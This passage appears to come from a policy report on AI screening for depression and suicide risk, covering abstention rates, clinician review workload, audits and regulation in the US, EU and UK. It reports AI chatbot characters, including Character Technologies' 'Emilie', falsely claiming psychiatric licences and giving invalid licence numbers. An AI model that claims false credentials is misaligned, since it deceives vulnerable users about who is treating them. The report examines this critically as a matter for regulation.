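| Depression only | 780 | 900 | 1,680 |
| Both, so the software abstains | 120 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| No depression only | 100 | 7,100 | 7,200 |

Only 46% of the people with the single answer "depression" have it, because the base rate is still 10%. The software now misses 100 cases instead of 150, but 2,800 people need a clinician instead of 2,200. If everyone in the first two rows gets the same interview, abstention has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. It becomes useful when the uncertain group gets a different next step, such as a 15-minute call from a nurse, which would take 280 hours in total, compared with 840 hours for full interviews.

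The first step also takes a lot of time. The 99 patients with depression must be typical of everyone with depression, including those the screen would miss, so the practice can't recruit them only from the patients it flags. At a base rate of 10%, it would have to interview about 1,000 people, which would take 750 hours. Several practices could share the work if their patients were similar.

A tool can meet its coverage guarantee and still not be useful. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the prediction sets contained the true outcome about 90% of the time, as intended, but 73% of the sets contained both possible outcomes.

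A tool can also abstain too rarely. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested software from Kintsugi, the voice start-up that employed three of the authors and later closed. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores above 0.5631 counted as signs of depression and scores below 0.4449 as none. The software referred everyone in between (920 of 4,456 people, or 21%) to a clinician. Among the rest, its sensitivity was 71% and its specificity 74%, measured against the PHQ-9 rather than an interview. A quarter of its negative results were wrong, compared with one of 57 for Cognoa's autism aid, which abstained for 68% of children.

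An abstention rate therefore means little without the error rate among the cases the software decided. Neither rate measures what happens to the cases passed to people. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in business, makes this point about the abstention rate. If the practice's nurse never makes the calls, 120 people with depression in the table get no more help than the 100 the software missed.

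### Who judges first

If the doctor forms a view before seeing the software's result, that view is independent, and the service learns what the doctor would have decided alone. Working in this order takes a little more time and may reduce accuracy somewhat.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. Seventy doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They were randomly assigned to see its analysis first or to answer first and then revise.

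| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Whether doctors saw the AI first or answered first made no significant difference overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 percentage points higher. Doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, but that difference could be due to chance.

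These results count against a rule that clinicians should always judge first. But the AI in this experiment was more accurate than the doctors, so they gained by moving towards its answer. Most of a depression screen's flags are wrong, so a doctor who moves towards them will make more false diagnoses. For a screen, then, the doctor should judge first. This reason will weaken as the software becomes more accurate, but a service will still need doctors' independent judgements to find out whether it has improved.

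The experiment also showed a problem with having the doctor answer first. Doctors pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced the AI's analysis, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. A doctor could then mistake a repetition of their own answer for a second opinion. The software should store its result before it receives the doctor's.

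In a screening service, a doctor can't be fully independent of the tool, because patients get appointments only when it flags them. A practice can partly solve this by adding some unflagged patients to the interview list without identifying them. Interviewers would then have reason to doubt that each patient had screened positive, and the practice could use the same interviews to audit unflagged patients. The scores can stay hidden until the interviewer has recorded a conclusion, but any report of suicidal thoughts must be visible from the start.

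### How the case reaches a clinician

A practice should save pop-ups for cases in which the clinician can act at once. The Vanderbilt alert trial showed that clinicians respond to pop-ups far more often than to a passive icon, but doctors would soon learn to close them if a practice used them for 2,200 depression flags. Routine flags can go on a work list that a named person must clear. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a systematic review, found that none of the studies it covered had examined the burden of alerts or set thresholds to suit clinicians' workflow.

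Clinicians also need to know what to do with a flag. Advisers to the Catalan project warned that alerts lose credibility when no one has defined a response. At Vanderbilt, clinicians who helped design the alerts asked for an easier way to record a suicide assessment, and the team built a form for it.

Most systems that ask for a reason do so only when a clinician rejects the output, which makes accepting it easier. A practice should ask for a reason whether the clinician accepts or rejects the output, and the reason should come from the interview. "Low mood most days since June, stopped seeing friends" shows that someone asked the patient, while "high score" does not. Writing reasons for 2,200 flags would take about 18 hours at 30 seconds each. Optional comments would yield far fewer reasons, as clinicians in the Vanderbilt trial left them in only 7% of appointments. Clinicians may paste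 in stock phrases, so a supervisor should read a sample.

The reviewer must be able to conduct a diagnostic interview and have the authority to overrule the software. In Leroy and colleagues' small autism study, trainees were wrong every time the software was, so a trainee should not be the only reviewer. Reviewers should also know how often the tool's flags are wrong in their own clinic. Without that figure, they can't tell whether agreeing with nine flags in ten is reasonable or a sign that they have stopped checking.

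Suicide risk should have its own referral route, triggered by the patient's answer to the question about it rather than by the total score. A patient could report thoughts of death nearly every day, score 3 for that question and still have a total of 9, below the usual cut-off of 10. The answer should go straight to a duty clinician, then to a second person if the first doesn't respond. If nobody can respond at night, patients should learn that before they answer, along with where to get immediate help.

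This route also needs staff. López-Fernández and colleagues cite studies in which 4.6% to 11.6% of adults who came to emergency departments for other reasons reported suicidal thoughts when asked. If 5% of the cohort did so, the duty clinicians would have 500 calls to make, which would take 167 hours at 20 minutes each. The first contact could be followed by steps like those in Catalonia's existing suicide-prevention programme, which requires a face-to-face psychiatric evaluation, then offers people at high risk a visit within 10 days and a telephone call after 30 days.

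### 1,650 hours of review

If the practice screens its 10,000 adults over a year and interviews everyone flagged, the work is easy to calculate:

2,200 flags × 45 minutes = 1,650 clinician hours

A clinician who does assessments for 25 hours a week, 44 weeks a year, provides 1,100 hours, so the practice needs one and a half clinicians. With one, it would receive 50 flags a week but have time to assess only 33, leaving about 730 people waiting at the end of the year.

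The practice could avoid the queue by shortening the review. If it paid for ten hours of review a week, each flag would get 12 minutes, enough to read the answers and record a decision but not to interview the patient. A person would still decide on every case, so the arrangement would meet the usual definition of a human in the loop.

At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, Chase Chick proposed addressing such understaffing with a rule requiring enough licensed professionals for the number of users. The rule is sound, though it would benefit a company like Chick's, which has licensed counsellors behind its app. According to the meeting summary, FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), Chick also wanted licence holders to be held accountable for failing to meet their responsibilities. This could punish a counsellor for a staffing level that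 a manager set. It would be fair only if counsellors could stop new cases when they had too many.

A practice can check for nominal review with data it already has. If interviewers in the cohort judged independently, they would confirm about 900 of the 2,200 flags, or 41%. If they confirm 80%, either the patients are unusually ill or the interviewers are accepting flags without judging them. Very short reviews are another warning sign.

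When interview hours run short, the practice can raise the cut-off or screen fewer people. The best cut-off may change with staffing, because the downside of passing a case to an expert depends on how busy the experts are (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026). With 1,100 hours, the practice could interview 1,467 people. Screening two-thirds of its patients at the usual cut-off would flag about 570 of the 1,000 people with depression. Screening everyone at a higher cut-off would flag roughly 750, if scores in each group follow a bell curve. The second option finds more cases, but the practice should tell patients that a low result doesn't rule out depression.

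### After the review

The patient's record should keep an unconfirmed flag separate from the list of diagnoses, in its own field showing the date, the score, the software version and whether a clinician has reviewed it. The clinical guide also recommends recording how the software's output influenced the decision, because this is hard to reconstruct later. If the paralegal's doctor finds no depression, the entry should change to "screen positive, not confirmed at interview", so that neither the next doctor nor a developer mistakes it for a diagnosis.

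Flags should also expire. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, and Vanderbilt's model predicts the next 30 days, so a flag from last spring is weak evidence about a patient today. Advisers to the Catalan project worried about alerts that would follow people who often visit emergency departments, and wanted the system to reflect changes in a patient's condition. But expiry could also hide neglect, so if nobody has reviewed a flag by its expiry date, the practice should contact the patient and repeat the screen instead of letting the flag disappear.

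Patients should be able to see a flag, correct the facts behind it and ask a different clinician to look again. Some will dispute a correct finding. For example, a man in a manic episode may insist that he is well, so the record should keep both the clinician's conclusion and his disagreement. A correction also has to reach every copy of the information, including referral letters and any data sent to the developer. This takes staff time, but a false label can harm the patient enough to justify it.

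The practice needs to audit unflagged patients as well as flagged ones. If one in ten people on the interview list were unflagged, the audit would add 244 interviews a year, taking 183 hours. About five of those patients would have depression, and anyone diagnosed would again need a second, independent interview. Finding five cases would be consistent with anywhere from about 50 to 370 missed cases among all 7,800 unflagged patients, so the audit would detect a severe decline in the tool's performance but not a modest one. Interviewing more people who scored just below the cut-off would find more of the missed cases, but the analysis would have to allow for the uneven sampling.

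Audits have to continue after a good first year. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* warns that a score can keep nearly the same AUC while the absolute risks it predicts drift too high or too low. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire clinical models. A practice should decide in advance what audit result would make it switch the software off.

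### A worked pathway for depression screening

Suppose a general practice with 10,000 adult patients wants software that gives the PHQ-9 online, asks a few more questions and produces a depression score as accurate as the screen in the cohort. The table shows a complete pathway and the basis for each step.

| Step | What the practice does | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Screens adults not already in treatment for depression, only to choose whom to interview | Disputed: trials have not shown that routine screening improves outcomes, and national bodies disagree |
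| Silent period | Hides the software's score for three months and interviews 100 flagged and 100 unflagged patients | Judgement, supported by silent tests that exposed failing models |
| Suicide risk | Sends any report of thoughts of death to a duty clinician the same day, whatever the total and even during the silent period | Judgement |
| Abstention | Has a nurse telephone patients whose answers are incomplete or contradictory | Judgement |
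| Message to the patient | Offers an appointment, names no disorder and checks on the patient within a month | Partly a trial: DISCOVER found no benefit from feedback and a possible short-term rise in suicidal thoughts; the appointment and the check are judgement |
| Alert to the clinician | Uses a pop-up for urgent cases and a work list for the rest | Partly a trial: pop-ups at Vanderbilt led to more suicide assessments, with no evidence on patients' outcomes |
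| Interview | Allows 45 minutes, with the score hidden until the clinician records a conclusion and a reason | Judgement: the one trial of order cited here used written medical cases and slightly favoured showing the AI first |
| Record | Enters a diagnosis only if the clinician makes one; a flag expires after 30 days, and an unreviewed one prompts a new screen | Judgement |
| Contestation | Lets the patient correct the facts and see another clinician | Judgement |
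| Audit | Mixes unflagged patients into the interview list and checks the results every three months | Judgement, with sample sizes from statistics |

The paralegal can take part because her treatment is for anxiety. She scores 14 and reports no thoughts of death, so she receives the message and books an appointment for the following week. The clinician knows that some people on the list were not flagged and asks about her mood without seeing her score. She describes poor sleep and worry about colleagues, but her mood is good on most days. The clinician asks about her mother's suicide, arranges a thyroid test and records "no depression at interview" with the reason. The clinician then sees the score, which doesn't change the conclusion, and the flag stays in the record as unconfirmed until it expires.

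After the silent period, the interviews, urgent calls and audit would take 2,000 hours a year, not counting any calls the nurse makes. The practice would need 1.8 clinicians for this work. With only one, it would have 750 hours left after the urgent calls and the audit, enough to interview 1,000 of the 2,200 people flagged. In that case, it should raise its cut-off before it starts, so that it doesn't promise appointments to 1,200 people it has no time to see.

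## Who may diagnose, and who answers for errors

No law requires most of that pathway. Legislators and regulators have instead limited what a company may sell, who may offer a diagnosis, and which decisions an organisation may leave to a computer.

### When software becomes a medical device

In the United States, a product's purpose largely determines whether it is a medical device. The FDA says the legal definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency can infer a company's intention from its statements, the product's design or how the company distributes it. An app that opens with "this is not a diagnosis" may therefore still be a device if it then tells users they have major depression.

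Congress excluded some software for clinicians from the definition in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
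4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Voice tools almost certainly fail the first condition. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences, and a depression test like Kintsugi's works in much the same way.

The fourth condition is the independent-review test. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating whom the software is for, what information it uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's data. In one example, software ranks depression treatments for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies, and it shows the doctor which parts of the patient's record it used. It still fails the test because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which ones involved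 similar patients.

Software for urgent decisions can't escape regulation either, because the FDA thinks a hurried professional has no time to check the reasoning and is more prone to automation bias. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the agency has not defined "time-critical". A general prediction of future heart trouble can escape regulation, but a prediction of heart trouble in the next 24 hours can't. Vanderbilt's 30-day suicide prediction falls between the two. Its pop-up also resembles an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, which is another of the FDA's examples of a device.

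The test has a serious gap because it covers what the software shows the professional but not whether the professional has time to look at it. A practice that allows 12 minutes for each flag could use the same unregulated software as one that allows 45.

### A mood tracker, a triage score and a chatbot

The table below shows roughly how the FDA would treat three common products under its two January 2026 guidance documents. The documents' examples don't include psychiatric triage, so the middle row is based on analogy.

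| Product | Version the FDA would probably leave alone | Changes that would bring it under device rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mood tracker | Records sleep, work and exercise, and claims that this may help people live well with anxiety | Claiming to treat an anxiety disorder, or telling users that their scores indicate depression |
| Triage score | Recommends self-help or an interview to a clinician, who can see the reasons and makes the decision | Sending the recommendation to the patient, closing the referral automatically, or warning of an imminent suicide attempt |
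| Diagnosing chatbot | None that gives patients a diagnosis | Telling a patient which disorder they have |

The mood tracker falls under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. For products that estimate body measurements such as heart rate, the guidance also allows a message suggesting that seeing a professional for an evaluation may help. The message can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or use a clinical threshold. If the agency applied the same limits to questionnaires, a tracker could suggest that the paralegal talk to someone but not tell her that a score of 14 means moderate depression. The FDA adds that qualifying as a wellness product does not show that a product is safe or works.

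The closest example to the triage score is software that recommends a single pathway for patients with chronic back pain, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. The FDA does not intend to regulate it if a professional reviews the recommendation and acts on it. The same software for acute back injuries would be a device. By this reasoning, a score that suggests to a nurse that a patient try self-help could go unregulated, but the clinic that automatically closed the paralegal's referral would be using a device.

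*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the FDA to introduce these relaxations without first asking for public comment.

A chatbot that gives patients a diagnosis does not qualify for the exclusion, which covers only software for professionals. A general chatbot whose maker says it is not for medical use is harder to classify. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's August paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. The FDA paper raises the question of whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. It also discusses how to weigh sending too many people to urgent care against sending too few, according to Mondaq's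 *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Rick Abramson, director of the agency's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

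Meanwhile, the FDA is letting a few unauthorised products reach patients. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, it can agree not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while a company collects data. Depression and anxiety together form one of four eligible areas, each with about ten places. The pilot requires clinician supervision, so it excludes chatbots that diagnose people on their own.

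### Illinois and other states

States license the people who diagnose and treat mental illness, and some have extended those laws to AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health. Only a licensed professional may offer it to the public, and that professional may not allow AI to:

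- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate with clients therapeutically;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The last ban has no exception for reviewed results. Read literally, it would stop a psychologist from using a voice test for depression even as one piece of evidence among many. The second ban would cover many intake chatbots, because the Act defines therapeutic communication to include any interaction in a clinical setting that is intended to diagnose. A paper-style PHQ-9 scored by a simple program is probably allowed, since it involves no AI in the usual sense.

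Professionals may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. If the software records or transcribes sessions, the client must first receive a written explanation and give specific consent. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. The owner of a general chatbot could argue that it qualifies as self-help material, but that argument would be weaker if the chatbot named disorders.

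The Act leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so its four bans seem to apply to a psychologist but not to a psychiatrist or the paralegal's doctor. Read literally, the definition would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The Act contains no explicit right for patients to sue, and no penalty under it appears to be public.

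Counts of similar laws differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists six states, leaving out Colorado and Maine and adding Utah. Moen, who writes for an app company, counted only laws that could be read on official sites, but included laws that regulate these chatbots without banning them. Another twelve laws, in eleven states, require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users in crisis to help.

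### The case against "Emilie"

The best-documented enforcement action relies on a much older law. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose platform lets users create and talk to AI characters. According to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), a state investigator told Emilie, a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, about feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. According to the complaint, the character also claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number.

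The state argues that this was the unlawful practice of medicine, and wants a court order to stop it. Mondaq's *No AI Law, No Problem* stressed that no court had ruled on the allegations, and warned that such laws could also expose an institution that deploys a chatbot to liability. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other sites also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers.

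A win for the state would not necessarily stop chatbots from naming disorders. Much of the complaint concerns false credentials, and a company could stop its chatbot from claiming those while still letting it tell users that they sound depressed. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI addresses diagnosis more directly. It alleges that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that made people think it could diagnose medical conditions, according to Mondaq's *Character Flaw*. If Florida proved this, the FDA could cite the same promotion to argue that diagnosis was an intended use.

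### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Software can qualify because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, as most diagnostic software does under EU device rules. It can also qualify because its use is on the Act's list, which includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care.

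Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A nurse could have a working override button and excellent training, but also four hundred files to review in an afternoon. The Act sets no minimum time per case, but a regulator could reasonably argue that oversight at that speed is not effective and that the nurse lacks support.

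These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They could therefore apply to an emergency triage tool eight months before they apply to a depression diagnosis aid.

### Can a triage score be an automated decision?

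Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts some uses of scores. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.

In the leading case, a bank refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, calculated the probability that the person would repay a debt. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection, because the bank might not know how the score worked and the scoring company would have no duty to explain it.

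Suppose the paralegal's clinic is in the EU, a company scores its referrals, and a clerk closes those below 15. The effect on her seems significant enough, since guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give decisions about access to health services as an example. If the clerk nearly always follows the score, the clinic is drawing strongly on it, and the company can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying that the clerk decides. If the software closes referrals by itself, the clinic's own decision is automated, and the rules apply without the SCHUFA ruling.

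There are good arguments against applying the ruling to triage. It concerned a credit case in which a low score almost always led to refusal. A psychiatrist who reads the file, as in the Kingston programme, makes a separate decision. Triage may also only delay care, and a patient whose appointment moves by a week would struggle to show a significant effect. A severely ill patient whose wait grows from one month to three would have a much stronger case.

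A court should also look separately at people above and below the cut-off. In the cohort of 10,000, independent interviewers rejected most flags, so a flag did not decide who received a diagnosis. But nobody interviewed the 7,800 people without a flag, so the score alone determined their outcome. That may not be significant for adults who never asked for help and lost nothing they had before, but it would be for patients referred by their doctors. A score that ends a referral without a real review therefore probably qualifies, while one that only informs an interview probably doesn't. The Court does not appear to have ruled on a health triage score.

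The GDPR normally lets health services process medical data to provide care, but if a score does qualify as an automated decision, the clinic needs the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The validity of consent is doubtful if patients who refuse lose the referral. The clinic must also protect patients' rights, usually by letting them obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. In 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data were used, and that a copy of the formula does not meet this requirement.

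### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, whether device rules apply depends on a product's purpose and how much its software does. They would usually cover software that analyses a patient's answers to diagnose or triage, but not a digital leaflet or simple diary. Companies can certify products in the lowest-risk class themselves, but those in Class IIa and above need an outside assessment. Limbic was the first company to obtain Class IIa certification for a mental health AI product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

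In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its call for evidence included a question on how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, health services and individuals. The commission was due to make its recommendations to the MHRA in 2026, but these would not themselves change the law.

Parliament has already changed the rule on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase directly relevant to nominal review. It relaxes the restrictions on such decisions for most data but keeps strict ones for health data.

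### Who pays for a wrong result

These device and data rules do not fully determine who compensates an injured patient. No published judgment appears to have decided who is liable for a wrong AI triage score or diagnosis in mental health. Courts would probably start from ordinary negligence and product liability, which tend to hold liable whoever had control over the mistake.

| What went wrong | Who controlled it | Likely claim |
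|---|---|---|
| An update made the software miss more cases, or its maker overstated its accuracy | Developer | Product liability or negligence |
| A clinic closed every referral below 15 | Health service | Negligence in organising care |
| A manager allowed 12 minutes for each flag | Health service | Negligence in organising care |
| A doctor heard about past mania but still recorded major depression | Clinician, often with an employer or insurer paying | Malpractice |

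Real cases will combine several of these. The developer may say that the clinic used the wrong cut-off, and the clinic may reply that the developer never disclosed the error rate for its patients. The injured person has to prove what caused the harm, usually without access to the software.

A new EU Product Liability Directive will make it easier to hold software makers liable for harm. It treats software as a product, covers medically recognised psychological harm, and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the injured person must still show that the defect or the link is likely. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that built a depression test from Kintsugi's released models could be liable for the finished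 product. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

In the United States, much of the law leaves responsibility with the clinician. Some software is exempt from FDA regulation because a professional is supposed to be able to check it. The Illinois General Assembly requires professionals to take "full responsibility" for the outputs of the AI they use. Both rules make sense if the professional has real control.

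Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. A nurse who has to sign off on four hundred files is in this position. The developer can point to a human in the loop and the manager to the nurse's signature, although the nurse chose neither the software nor the workload.

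Reviewers should keep some liability, because a doctor who ignores clear evidence of mania should answer for it. It would be fair to judge reviewers by what they could have done with the time and information they had, and to hold the service responsible for providing both.

Liability can also distort the review. Very few of Vanderbilt's flags preceded a suicide attempt, so an attempt will rarely follow when a doctor dismisses one. But when one does, the patient's lawyer will have a dated warning that the doctor dismissed. Few people sue over an unnecessary conversation or a mistaken diagnosis of mild depression, so a cautious doctor may accept flags for self-protection, which would add to the false diagnoses. A written reason for each decision gives doctors some protection when they disagree with the software.

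A single organisation can take on all three roles. Fierce Healthcare reports that, as part of the FDA pilot, Limbic will offer therapy by an AI voice agent and has set up its own medical group, whose clinicians remain responsible for each patient. A patient harmed there would have fewer companies to choose between when seeking redress. But the clinicians who must overrule the software when it is wrong would work for the company that makes it, and Limbic's chief executive says the aim is to support many more patients with the clinicians available.
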